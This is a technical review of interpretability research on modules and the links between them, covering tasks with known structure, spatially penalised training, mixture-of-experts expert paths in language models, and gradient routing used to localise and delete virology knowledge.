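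Shuffled assignments would show how much agreement to expect by chance. For the ablation gaps, researchers could assign classes to modules at random thousands of times and recalculate the gap. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 10,000 such permutations of tasks, and repeats the test with three kinds of ablation. For links, the shuffle should take place within each class. If cat pictures that go to A rather than B are also more likely to go to C, exchanging the fc2 winners among cat pictures will destroy that pattern but leave the dominant modules unchanged. The corresponding statistic is the mutual information between the winners in the two layers, calculated within each class and then averaged:

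$$I(M_2;M_3\mid C)=\sum_c p(c)\sum_{i,j}p(i,j\mid c)\ln\frac{p(i,j\mid c)}{p(i\mid c)\,p(j\mid c)}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the winning modules in fc2 and fc3. The statistic is zero if, once we know the class, knowing the winner in fc2 doesn't help predict the winner in fc3. It would be more informative than a flow diagram, although shared backgrounds could still raise it.

Leaving out the class makes this problem worse. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) defines a coupling coefficient for neighbouring layers with top-1 routing. The coefficient doesn't depend on how the experts are numbered, and it would measure the resemblance that Rossigneux and Haroun judged by eye. But in the paper's theory, strong coupling is a sign that both layers follow the same underlying division of the data, so coupling alone can't replace the swap.

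All these measurements would need several training runs of both the constrained and the unconstrained network. Modules are numbered arbitrarily in each run, so researchers should compare quantities that don't depend on the numbering, such as the number of bands, the retention of class pairs and the distribution of $L$ over all routes. If strong links appeared in every run but between different groups of classes, competition might reliably produce chains, though not the same ones each time.

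These tests would take little compute in a network this small, but no results from them seem to have appeared. The British Machine Vision Conference (BMVC) includes the paper in its *accepted papers* (2026), a list of 404 chosen from 1,448 submissions. Haroun's *Publications* page lists no sequel or code release, but it still describes the paper as submitted, so it predates the acceptance.

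## Tests on tasks whose structure is known

Nobody knows which modules an ImageNet classifier should have, so Rossigneux and Haroun had nothing to check their flow diagrams against. When a task is built from known functions, researchers know in advance which modules and links to expect. If some outputs depend only on one picture and the rest only on another, a network that divides the work cleanly should have two strands with no connections between them. If one step uses the result of another, the modules that perform them should be linked. Researchers can then count the links that a method misses and the ones it wrongly reports.

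Csordás and colleagues used tasks like this, but they had to know the separate functions to find the weights for each. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) took on a harder problem. They trained a network on the whole task, then tried to work out the functions and their order from the network alone.

### Wiring that hides the structure

Most of the tasks are logic functions on a few bits, drawn as graphs of simple gates such as AND and OR. A sub-function is a closely connected group of gates. The first task has four inputs and four outputs. Outputs 1 and 2 depend only on inputs 1 and 2, and outputs 3 and 4 only on inputs 3 and 4.

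Patil and colleagues trained nine networks on this task until they made no errors. They then measured how strongly each input $i$ connects to each output $j$:

$$\pi(i,j)=\sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\;\prod_{w\,\in\,\text{path}}|w|$$

The tests multiply the absolute weights along each path and then add up the products for all paths. In the networks with one hidden layer, the paths between related inputs and outputs were significantly stronger than the others. None of the networks with two or three hidden layers passed these tests.

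Every network had learned the task, so the deeper ones must have kept the two halves apart in a way that path strength does not measure. Cancellation is a likely explanation. If an input reaches an unrelated output by two paths with products of +3 and −3, its effects can cancel even though the path strength is 6. With 24 units per layer, 24 paths connect each input to each output in a network with one hidden layer, and 13,824 in a network with three. A deep network can therefore mix signals and later separate them in many more ways.

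### Pruning, clustering and merging

Patil and colleagues remove this excess wiring in two stages, pruning units first and then individual connections. To prune units, they estimate how much the loss would change if each hidden unit's activation were zero, delete the units with the smallest effect and retrain. They repeat this for as long as the network regains its original accuracy. When it doesn't, they return to the last successful version and halve the number of units they remove at a time, until they cannot remove even one. They prune connections in the same way, starting with the smallest weights.

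In a task where 16 outputs reuse two gates, which in turn depend on three earlier ones, pruning connections alone usually reduced the second hidden layer to two important units but failed to reduce the first to three. The researchers suspect that early pruning removed some connections from every unit, leaving none with enough inputs to compute a densely connected gate. Pruning units before connections solved the problem.

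Next they cluster the units within each layer. They record which units in later layers each unit can still reach, and put units with similar destinations in the same cluster. Finally they merge clusters in adjacent layers. If $e_{ij}$ is the number of connections from cluster $i$ to cluster $j$ in the next layer, the two merge when

$$\frac{e_{ij}}{\sum_{j'}e_{ij'}}\ge\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{e_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}e_{i'j}}\ge\delta$$

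The first fraction is the share of $i$'s outgoing connections that lead to $j$, and the second is the share of $j$'s incoming connections that come from $i$. The threshold $\delta$ is 0.9 for logic functions and 0.6 for tasks with pictures of digits. Suppose clusters A and B in one layer have these connections to C and D in the next:

| | To C | To D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 18 | 2 | 20 |
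| From B | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 25 | 15 | 40 |

Module A sends 90% of its connections to module C, and these make up 72% of the connections C receives. Module B sends 65% of its connections to module D, and these make up 87% of the connections D receives. With a threshold of 0.6, A merges with C and B merges with D, giving two modules that each span both layers. With a threshold of 0.9, nothing merges and there are four modules. The lower threshold allows many connections between the merged modules, in this case 9 of 40.

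Golechha and colleagues proposed matching clusters across layers in this way but did not test it. Merged clusters represent one sub-function that occupies several layers. Connections between clusters that stay separate are candidate links. The rule ignores the size of the weights, which is more reasonable here than in an ordinary network because pruning has already removed most of the connections the task does not need.

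### What the method recovered

Patil and colleagues first tried the method on four logic functions, including one with no separable parts as a control. They ran 36 trials per function, using three widths, three depths and four random starting points. The success rate was high when the network had more layers than the function needed.

A harder function has five levels, counting its inputs and outputs. Two sub-functions take separate inputs, a third combines their results, and two more use the third's output. Networks with at least five levels could recover all five sub-functions. Shallower networks still showed the two input modules but fused everything after them into one module. This may accurately describe the shallower networks, because a flatter graph can represent the same function.

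Many of the failed trials on this kind of task also produced a valid graph for the right function, but it had two to six more connections than the intended one. When each output sub-function appeared only once, several graphs were equally small, so there was no single right answer. In tasks where two sub-functions shared all their inputs, the researchers also found some structures that they couldn't match to any valid graph.

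In the simpler of two tasks with handwritten digits, a network receives two pictures side by side and has to name both digits. The method found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials. When modules share no connections, the wiring is enough to determine whether each one is a chain running through the layers. The label for the left-hand digit can only come through the left-hand module, so removing the other module cannot affect it. But this task is easy, because the inputs and outputs for the two digits are already separate and the modules don't need to exchange information.

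The second task does require links between modules. The network again sees two digits, now from 0 to 7, and has to compute three logic functions of their binary values. A sensible solution would recognise each digit in its own module and pass the values to three output modules. The method usually found the output modules, and it found the two input modules in deeper networks. However, it rarely assigned the middle-layer units to one input module or the other, and usually put them all in a single cluster. It therefore did worst in the layers that would have to carry the digits' values to the logic functions.

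Patil and colleagues suggest that the networks were not deep enough. Another possibility is that the middle layers keep the digits apart in a way that clusters of whole units cannot show. Saha and colleagues examined recurrent networks that had learned many cognitive tasks and that earlier researchers had judged not to be modular. When they looked for separate directions of activity, they found sharp double dissociations, meaning that they could disrupt either of two tasks without disrupting the other.

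### Units with positions

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, changed the training itself. Their method, Brain-Inspired Modular Training, gives each unit a position in space and charges the network for long connections, much as a brain has to spend energy and volume on long nerve fibres. Leaving aside a similar charge for the units' constant terms, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{\text{connections}} d\,|w|, \qquad d = A\,|u-u'|+y$$

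Here $u$ and $u'$ are the positions of the two units along their layers, from 0 to 1, and $y$ is the gap between the layers. In several experiments, $A$ is 2 and $y$ is 0.1. A connection between units at the same position has length 0.1, and one that crosses half the layer has length 1.1, so its penalty is eleven times as large for the same weight.

Gradual changes to the weights can leave two useful units stuck on the wrong sides of a layer. Every 200 steps, the method therefore takes the units with the largest total weights and tries swapping each with others in its layer. The units keep their connections when they move, so the network computes the same function, but the connections may become shorter.

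Giving units positions also makes it easier to match modules across layers, because units that work together tend to line up from one layer to the next. A strand is then visible in a drawing of the network.

Liu and colleagues tested this on formulas with known structure:

| Formula | What the trained network showed |
|---|---|
| $y_1=x_2^2+\sin(\pi x_4)$ and $y_2=(x_1+x_3)^3$ | Two parallel strands, each with only its own inputs |
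| $x_1^2$, $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2$ | One hidden layer with three active units, for the three squares |
| $y=\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2+(x_3-x_4)^2}$ | One hidden layer with a single active unit, which closely follows the quantity under the root |

The last of these is good evidence for a link. The earlier layers compute the quantity under the root and pass it through a single unit to the later layers, which take the root. The link joins very small parts, but its location and content are clear. The simplicity made the network less accurate, with an error on this formula about eleven times that of an ordinary network, though still small.

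Another network learned to add numbers modulo 59 and formed three parallel modules. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but in a simple majority vote the two remaining modules could usually still agree on the answer. It seems more likely that each module provides partial evidence and that the network needs the sum. If so, no module would pass a sufficiency test alone, although all three are necessary.

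Changing the initial weights by around one millionth left the modules mostly in the same places but noticeably altered the wiring between the second hidden layer and the output. A single drawing may therefore show one of several ways to solve the task. All of these networks were small enough to inspect by eye, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the method would work on larger ones.

### Finding circuits in the spatial networks

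In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) asked whether brain-inspired modular training makes it easier for an automatic procedure to find circuits. The networks recognised handwritten digits, and the procedure looked for a circuit that detects circles. It gave a network an image of a 3, replaced one activation at a time with its value for an 8, and kept the units whose replacement brought the output closest to the output for an 8. A second test looked for a circuit that detects straight lines.

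The "gap" in this table is the average difference between the circuit's outputs and the full network's outputs in the circle test.

| Training | Gap | Search time | Sparsity of circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 95.4 s | 86.4% |
| Penalty on weights only | 2.34 | 94.3 s | 95.5% |
| Penalty and swaps | 1.95 | 94.8 s | 96.3% |
| Penalty on length | 1.80 | 94.3 s | 98.2% |
| Penalty on length and swaps (full method) | 1.27 | 93.8 s | 98.6% |

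The full method did best on all three measures, but penalizing weights at all accounted for most of the reduction in the gap. For straight lines, the simple penalty reduced the gap from 7.12 to 1.38 and the full method reduced it to 1.33, a difference well within the margin of error. In both tests, the search was less than 3% faster than in an ordinary network. Swaps increased the memory needed for training by almost half.

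Nainani's test has no known correct circuit to compare the results with. Nobody knows whether these networks contain a circle detector, and a network could tell a 3 from an 8 without one. The procedure found smaller circuits that better matched the full network, but the results don't show that they were the right ones.

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied a version of the spatial method to agents that learn by trial and error to move around a small grid. Part of this task's structure is known, because moves along one axis should depend mainly on positions along that axis. An algorithm grouped the units into modules that span several layers, based on their connections and how closely their activity matched. The modules corresponded to axes. Disabling one module in the network of an agent on a three-dimensional grid reduced forward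 and backward moves by 83%, and disabling one in another network reduced up and down moves by 95%.

With a weaker penalty, the separation was less even. In one such network, disabling the module for vertical moves reduced vertical moves by 91%, but disabling the module for horizontal moves reduced horizontal moves by only 42%. As the penalty increased, modules emerged first in the later layers, while the first layer still shared information. When the agent had to go to one of two keys, both modules used the identity of the target key, which both need, at every penalty strength. By the time modules emerged, success had fallen by 11–13% in the tasks with moving obstacles and by less than 1% in the key task. Soligo and colleagues disabled each module in all its layers at once, so they measured the effect of the whole module but did not test the connections between its layers.

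### Mixing in the right layer

A more precise test specifies the layer in which information ought to pass between strands. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 units to compute four unrelated functions, each of its own input. They added a penalty that multiplies each squared weight by the squared activation it carries:

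$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WA}}=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i,j} W_{\ell,ij}^2\,h_{\ell,j}^2$$

In the penalty, $W_{\ell,ij}$ is the weight from unit $j$ in layer $\ell$ to unit $i$ in the next layer, and $h_{\ell,j}$ is the activation of unit $j$. The penalty imitates noise that grows with a unit's activity. A network can let irrelevant inputs flow towards an output as long as their effects cancel. Noise disrupts this cancellation, so separate strands are more reliable. With this penalty, the network formed four strands that ran through every layer, while an ordinary penalty on squared weights produced no such strands.

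Qian and colleagues then required the network to mix two of the four quantities, either before or after applying the functions. In both cases, information passed between modules only where the task required it. When the mixing came first, the first set of weights had three modules, one of which joined the two mixed inputs, and the later sets had four. When the mixing came last, the network kept four separate modules until the final set of weights.

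This is some evidence that training can put links in the right places, although it comes from the weights and not from switching off modules. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of separate functions. If a network needed examples at ten points along each input, four inputs would take 10,000 combinations and eight would take 100 million. The penalty helps the network find the modular solution but does not specify which inputs belong together.

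### Five rules in one network

Most of the tasks so far use separate inputs. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) instead trained a network to compute $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ all at once from the same two seven-bit numbers, $a$ and $b$. The network had three hidden layers of 300 units and a separate set of outputs for each result. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights, similar in purpose to the one used to train Gao and colleagues' sparse language models, favored solutions with few connections.

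They switched off each weight in turn to see how much it affected each rule. A weight's score depends on $p_r$, the share of its importance that belongs to rule $r$:

$$z=\frac{\sum_r p_r^2-\frac15}{1-\frac15}$$

A weight that matters for only one rule scores 1, one that matters equally for two scores 0.375, and one that matters equally for all five scores 0. A layer's score is the average of its weights' scores, with important weights counting more. To track the scores during training, the researchers used a faster estimate of the effect of removing each weight.

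Without the penalty, the median scores at the end of training were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 for the weights leading into the first, second and third hidden layers. With a strong penalty, the score for the third layer rose from 0.52 after 1,000 passes through the data to 0.88 after 5,000. The second layer levelled off at an intermediate score, and the first remained weakly specialized. Doubling the penalty made the third layer specialize earlier but left its final score almost unchanged, at 0.87.

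This pattern fits the task, because all five rules start from the same two numbers. It also partly reflects the network's design. The third hidden layer feeds directly into outputs that are already assigned to particular rules, so if a unit stays connected to only one rule's outputs, all the weights leading into that unit count as specialized. Still, the pattern agrees with Rossigneux and Haroun's finding that later layers are easier to divide.

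Shi and colleagues next kept only the most important quarter of the weights in each layer for a given rule. With the strong penalty, these sub-networks performed their own rule almost as well as the full network did, but they seem to have been only partly specialized. In a related experiment that gave one rule five times the usual weight in training, a sub-network's relative accuracy on its own rule was at best about 16 to 19 percentage points above its average on the other four. Accuracy is measured per bit, so guessing gets about half the bits right, which makes differences between rules look smaller.

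One test used the rule $a(a+b)$, which contains another of the rules, $a+b$. The researchers fed $a$ and $b$ to the addition sub-network, then gave its answer, together with $a$, to the multiplication sub-network. They also tried computing $a^2$ and $ab$ separately and adding the results. Both methods worked without retraining and, with strong penalties, matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on $a(a+b)$.

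The sub-networks are reusable, but it was the researchers who connected them, by rounding the output of one to zeros and ones and feeding it into the input of the next. Inside the original network, the circuit for $a(a+b)$ may use the addition circuit, or it may do its own addition, as Csordás and colleagues' networks did when they learned the same operation twice. One could test this by disrupting the addition circuit partway through the network and checking whether the errors in $a(a+b)$ match those a wrong sum would cause.

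### Tasks without an answer key

These experiments show that researchers can recover structure across several layers, including some links, when a task has that structure and the network is deep enough to express it. Recovering it in a natural task is harder, partly because the researchers used the known structure to develop their methods as well as to test them. Patil and colleagues chose the clustering settings that most often recovered the known graphs. Two of the criteria they tried for choosing the number of clusters succeeded 99% of the time, and two others only 49%. The criteria could disagree just as much in an ordinary image classifier, where researchers would have no known graph to check them against.

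The training settings also matter. For the reused sub-function, one set of networks with three hidden layers showed the right structure in 25% of trials at the lowest learning rate and in all trials at the highest. Every network in that comparison had learned the task perfectly, so the researchers could not have used accuracy to choose the learning rate.

Natural tasks also come with less information about their structure. Shi and colleagues knew which outputs belonged to which rule, and the inputs in most of the other tasks were already separate. A photograph of a dog has a single label and no list of steps, and there may be several equally good ways to get from the photograph to the label. If a method finds only one module in the middle of an image classifier, the task may have no separate steps at that point, or the method may have missed them, as it probably did with the two digits.

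Built tasks could still help researchers judge how far to trust a method. They could build a known circuit into a network about as large and deep as the one they want to study, then measure how often the method finds the circuit's real links and how often it reports false ones. Those error rates would apply to a natural task only to the extent that the built task resembles it, which is hard to judge without already knowing the natural task's structure.

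## Expert paths and assigned modules in language models

Many large language models are mixtures of experts, so they already contain modules. When Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) wrote *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, the ten top-ranked models with published designs on one leaderboard were all mixtures of experts. Researchers can therefore look for module chains in models that do much more than classify pictures. They can easily record an expert path, the sequence of experts that a token passes through, but showing that the experts on a path depend on one another is much harder.

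### How a token gets its experts

A transformer layer first uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens, then processes each token separately in a feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that network with many smaller ones, the experts, and a router that chooses between them. The router is usually just a matrix of weights, $R$, with one row per expert. Multiplying the token's residual stream, $h$, by this matrix gives each expert a score, and the $k$ experts with the highest scores process the token:

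$$s = Rh,\qquad g_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in T}e^{s_j}},\qquad y=\sum_{i\in T} g_i\,E_i(h)$$

Here $T$ is the set of selected experts, $E_i(h)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i$ is its share of the total weight. The layer adds $y$ to the residual stream. For example, if four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the layer uses the top two, the first gets a weight of 0.73, the second gets 0.27, and the other two contribute nothing.

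Studies of expert paths usually record only the highest-scoring expert in each layer, but Qwen3-30B-A3B, which appears in several of them, uses 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers. Athmaram and colleagues found that the top expert normally gets about 42% of the weight, so more than half goes to experts left out of the path. The path also omits attention, which can bring in results that different experts computed for earlier tokens.

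### What single experts respond to

If each expert covered one subject, such as medicine or mathematics, researchers could label the experts and read a path as a list of subjects. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested this idea in *RouterInterp* on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, and OLMoE, a smaller open model. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted whether the model would select it. A language model described each feature, and they grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

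An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 in OLMoE. Random features would fall into 16.6 clusters on average, and the features of an expert with a single subject would all fall into one. The experts are therefore somewhat more coherent than chance but far from having one subject each. For example, one expert responded to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

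Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering much. Pressure to use all the experts evenly can spread a subject over many of them, much as Wang and colleagues found with documents.

They could still explain much of the routing by describing each expert as a list of unrelated cases. Their method, RouterInterp, finds up to 45 features that influence an expert's selection. For each feature, it shows a language model passages in which the feature is active, some where the expert was selected and some where it was not. The language model then writes a description, which a second model uses to predict whether the expert was selected in new passages.

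These predictions scored 0.49 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.60 for OLMoE on a scale where 1 is perfect. Lists of each expert's most common tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34, and always guessing "selected" would score 0.26. The descriptions are useful but miss a lot. They also describe when an expert is selected, which may be a poor guide to what it does to the token. Lasy and colleagues suggest that paths might be easier to interpret than single experts.

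### What the router can and cannot read

Ye and colleagues studied paths by separating the part of the residual stream that can affect routing from the part that cannot. A router's scores depend only on the directions in its weight matrix. The researchers found a set of perpendicular directions, $V$, that covers all the rows of $R$, and projected the stream onto them:

$$h_{\text{readable}} = VV^{T}h,\qquad h_{\text{unreadable}} = h-VV^{T}h$$

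For example, suppose the stream has three numbers, and the router has two experts with weights (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A token with the stream (3, 1, 2) gives them scores of 4 and 2. The readable part is (2, 2, 2) and the unreadable part is (1, −1, 0). The scores depend on the first two numbers only through their sum, so a token with the stream (1, 3, 2) gets the same scores. The selected experts still receive the difference between those numbers, because they process the whole stream.

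In GPT-OSS-20B, the stream has 2,880 dimensions and each router has 32 experts, so a router can read at most 32 independent directions, or about 1% of the total. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the limit is about 6%.

Ye and colleagues applied this split to six models with 7 billion to 106 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a token's top expert from each part of the stream.

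| Part of the stream | Accuracy for the current layer's expert | Accuracy for the next layer's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | about 99% | about 35% |
| Unreadable | about 67% | about 65–75% |

They infer that experts hand off between layers by transforming the unreadable part of the stream to prepare what the next router will read. If so, this would be a mechanism for links, since an expert's output would help determine which expert comes next.

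The probes are weaker evidence for this than they may seem. The 99% figure confirms that the split works, but it follows almost directly from the definition of the readable part. The unreadable part predicts the current expert with 67% accuracy even though it cannot influence that choice. It predicts the next expert about equally well, so its accuracy there might also reflect general information about the token.

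The next router also has its own weights, and most of the directions it reads are probably among the 99% that the current router cannot read. Information in those directions could therefore reach the next router even if the experts in between added nothing. To test for a hand-off, researchers would have to change an expert's output and see whether the next layer selects different experts.

The same problem affects another of their findings, that the unreadable part stays similar from one layer to the next while the readable part changes much more. If two routers read different directions, their readable parts will differ even when the stream hasn't changed.

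The split is more informative about what routers do not use. In all six models, information about the text's language and the token's identity and position was mostly in the part routers cannot read, especially in the middle layers. This helps explain why earlier researchers found only weak relationships between these properties and the choice of expert.

### Tokens that share a path

Ye and colleagues then ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through GPT-OSS-20B. They recorded each token's top expert in layers 8 to 16 and grouped tokens whose top experts matched in all nine layers. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages, and a third contained brands such as Adidas, Lenovo and McDonald's. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons followed visibly different paths depending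 on whether they marked a type in program code, introduced a list or separated hours from minutes.

To find out which part of the stream produces such groups, the researchers sorted tokens into 32 clusters at each layer, using only the readable part. They grouped tokens whose clusters matched at all nine layers, then repeated the process with the unreadable part and with the whole stream. The table shows the average number of different tokens in a sample of ten from one group.

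| Part used for clustering | Different tokens out of ten |
|---|---|
| Readable | 4.3 |
| Unreadable | 1.1 |
| Whole stream | 1.4 |

Clusters based on the unreadable part mostly repeat a single token, while clusters based on the readable part contain different tokens with something in common. This is good evidence that routers respond to something more abstract than the token itself. However, the figure of 4.3 describes these clusters, not the model's actual expert paths.

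Such specific groups are partly to be expected, because nine choices among 32 experts sort tokens very finely. Nine layers with 32 experts each allow $32^9$ paths, or about 35 trillion, which is 3.5 million times the number of tokens. Two tokens will usually share a path only if their streams are similar in all nine layers, and tokens like that tend to have similar meanings. The groups are not accidental, though, because if the 10 million tokens took paths at random, only one or two pairs would match.

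Other fine-grained ways of sorting the stream could also produce coherent groups. At least 95% of the groups passed an automatic check for interpretability, regardless of which part of the stream the researchers used. A useful control would be to replace each router with a random matrix of the same size, record which expert it would have selected, and check whether tokens that share these hypothetical paths are as similar as tokens that share real ones.

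In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) report that 7.18 million tokens followed 6.26 million different paths through their standard model, which had 24 layers of 16 experts. At least 74% of the tokens must therefore have followed a path that no other token took. A complete path in such a model is usually specific to one token in one context, which makes it a poor candidate for a reusable circuit.

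Even when many tokens share a path, the group's label describes the path as a whole and doesn't show what each expert contributes. The shared path would look the same whether the expert in layer 8 recognises words about places and the one in layer 12 adds that the place is abroad, all nine experts do similar work, or most of them do very little.

### Models with fewer paths

Gu and colleagues also tried to make paths more regular by using the same router for four layers in a row. The stream changes only gradually from layer to layer, so a shared router tends to pick the expert with the same number each time. Tokens kept the same expert between neighbouring layers 85.6% of the time, compared with 62% for separate routers after the researchers had matched the experts' numbers as well as they could. The number of different paths fell to 5.11 million, and average accuracy on eight tasks rose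 from 47.5% to 49.6%. In a model with 16 billion parameters, accuracy on 12 tasks rose from 48.4% to 50.3%.

The regularity doesn't show that the experts are linked, because the layers share a router. The same router weights select expert 3 in one layer and expert 3 in the next, so the two are chosen together whether or not the second uses the first one's output.

A more promising experiment limited the number of paths directly. The researchers found the most common paths after 1.25% of training, then allowed only those paths for the rest. Average accuracy was 46.2% with 10 paths, 48.2% with 100, and 48.9% with 500, about the same as the 48.7% of a model without the restriction. This suggests that a language model can perform well with few enough paths for an analyst to examine one by one. It doesn't mean that an ordinary model's other paths are unnecessary, because the experts in this experiment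 had most of training to adapt to the restriction.

Gu and colleagues also shuffled the experts at every layer, so that tokens went to the wrong ones. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 5,328% with separate routers but only by 237% with shared routers. They consider the shared-router model's greater robustness an advantage. It may be a drawback for interpretability, because experts that can replace one another are less likely to have distinct roles or to depend on particular earlier experts.

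### What happens when researchers change the path

An expert's place on a path is weak evidence of how much it matters. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested four statistics used to judge an expert's importance, including how often the router selects it and how strongly it responds. At 200 token positions per test, they removed the active expert that ranked highest on a statistic, then the one that ranked lowest, and compared the damage. Across five layers in each of three models, none of the statistics reliably predicted which removal would do more harm.

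Much of the damage was also very small. In OLMoE, the researchers removed the seven strongest of a token's eight active experts in a single layer. In the five layers they tested between 0 and 9, this raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average, typically cutting the probability of the correct next token by less than 8%. In the last layer, it raised the loss by 0.431 nats, which corresponds to a cut of about 35% in that probability. The residual stream carries a token's information past a damaged layer, and later layers may make up for much of what is missing.

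This may not be true of every design. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a model with hundreds of experts per layer. Removing one expert cut the probability that "brain" would follow "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%.

A token's usual path may not be the only good one. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) explains that standard training never runs the experts the router did not select, so it cannot show whether one of them would have done better. Routing tends to settle early in training, and some paths may persist only because they were selected early.

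Athmaram and colleagues ran the most direct test of whole paths, following up the finding about colons. They identified the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B most often uses for colons in clock times, then raised those experts' scores in layers 8 to 39 while the model continued a piece of code after a colon. Normally the model would write a type there, such as "int" or "float". With the clock-time path, the share of digits in its output rose from 8.7% to 79.2%, compared with 1.8% for a random path. Forcing the choice of experts can therefore change what the model writes.

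Paths for subjects had a weaker effect. The researchers built a path from Chinese words about religion and applied it to neutral English prompts. The probability of English religious words rose to 7.1 times its level with a random path, but was still only about 0.8%. Because the path was built from Chinese words, the increase can't come from repeating the original words. A path for money had a similar but smaller effect on probabilities, and the model wrote no more about money than before.

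Digits may have had more effect because a model that has just written several digits is likely to write more. This would explain why 60% of the output was still digits when the researchers forced the path for only the first four tokens.

This treatment worked strongly for only two of nine subjects, religion and money, and weakly for a third, law. The path for nature made words about nature slightly less likely and words about religion more likely. The religion path had a smaller effect in two of the three other models and no positive effect in the third.

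The intervention was also unnaturally strong, since it raised the chosen expert's weight from about 0.42 to 0.96. When Athmaram and colleagues gave the religion experts a weight close to the normal one, religious words were still 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model. The effect disappeared when the experts had only an equal share of the weight, one eighth.

These experiments test something like sufficiency, because forcing a path can produce the behaviour associated with it. There is much less evidence on necessity. Removing a single expert that the model itself had selected did not reliably hurt performance on religious words more than removing a comparable expert did, and nobody seems to have removed a whole path.

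Forcing a path doesn't show whether its experts depend on one another either. Forcing experts in all the middle layers had a much larger effect than forcing only the few that Chinese and English religious words shared. That would happen if each expert built on the one before, but also if each separately made religious words a little more likely. Researchers could distinguish these cases by forcing the earlier and later halves of a path separately and then together. If the later experts depend on the earlier ones, forcing both halves should have a larger effect than their separate effects combined.

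Xu and colleagues provide better evidence that one layer affects the experts in later layers. When they replaced experts in two language models, they also tried to predict how each replacement would shift the model's preference between two answers. A standard method of extrapolating from the effects of small changes had an average error of 0.055 in one model and 0.12 in the other. When they kept later layers from switching experts, the errors fell to 0.0002 and 0.0014. The replacements must therefore have changed which experts later layers selected, as a hand-off would require.

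However, most of the effect remained without those switches, so it must have passed through the contents of the stream, either to later experts that would have been active anyway or straight to the output. An expert path does not record this influence, so two tokens could follow the same path even if the experts on it passed different information to one another for each token.

### Modules that run through the whole model

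Some researchers instead train modules that extend through many layers from the start. Wang and colleagues do this in EMO with a shared pool of experts for each document. To form the pool, the router first calculates a probability for each expert at every token. The layer then averages these over the document's $T$ tokens and keeps the $d$ experts with the highest averages:

$$\mathcal{D}=\text{top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\right)$$

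Tokens in one document usually concern the same subject, so experts that work together on a subject get trained together, without anyone having to label the subjects.

EMO has 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for each token, and it performed about as well as a standard model trained on the same trillion tokens. When Wang and colleagues clustered tokens by their routing, EMO's clusters corresponded to subjects such as health or US politics, while the standard model's corresponded to things like prepositions and proper names. The standard model's clusters fit with the paths in GPT-OSS-20B, which grouped words with similar meanings but not whole subjects. In both EMO and the standard model, the early layers distinguished subjects much less than the later ones.

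A quarter of EMO's experts could handle a subject almost as well as the full model, so a group of experts that runs through every layer can be nearly sufficient for one kind of text. The group is still not a module chain, because each layer makes its own choice of eight experts from a pool of 32 for each token, and each choice has over 10 million possible combinations. The pool narrows the search for a circuit, but an analyst would still have to find the circuit within it.

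Gradient routing gives researchers more control over where a model learns something. During training, a network works backwards from its errors to find out how each weight should change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply these signals by a mask that depends on the training example:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

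Here $L$ is the loss, $v$ is a unit, and the sum covers the units $u$ that receive the output of $v$. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. Setting an $\alpha$ to 0 blocks the training signal on that connection, so the example does not update the weights behind it. The network still uses all its parts to make predictions.

In one experiment, a network was trained to compress pictures of digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the pictures. During training, masks directed learning about the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and learning about 5–9 to the other 16. A separate network that received only the second 16 numbers could reconstruct 5–9 but produced nearly the same blur for each digit from 0–4.

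Cloud and colleagues also trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. They directed what it learned from 20 virology words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. They then deleted those units and briefly retrained the model on general text. As a stricter test, they let it relearn from two documents about virology and related biology. The table shows how much higher the loss was than before the deletion.

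| Text | Straight after deletion | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology and related biology | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| General text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

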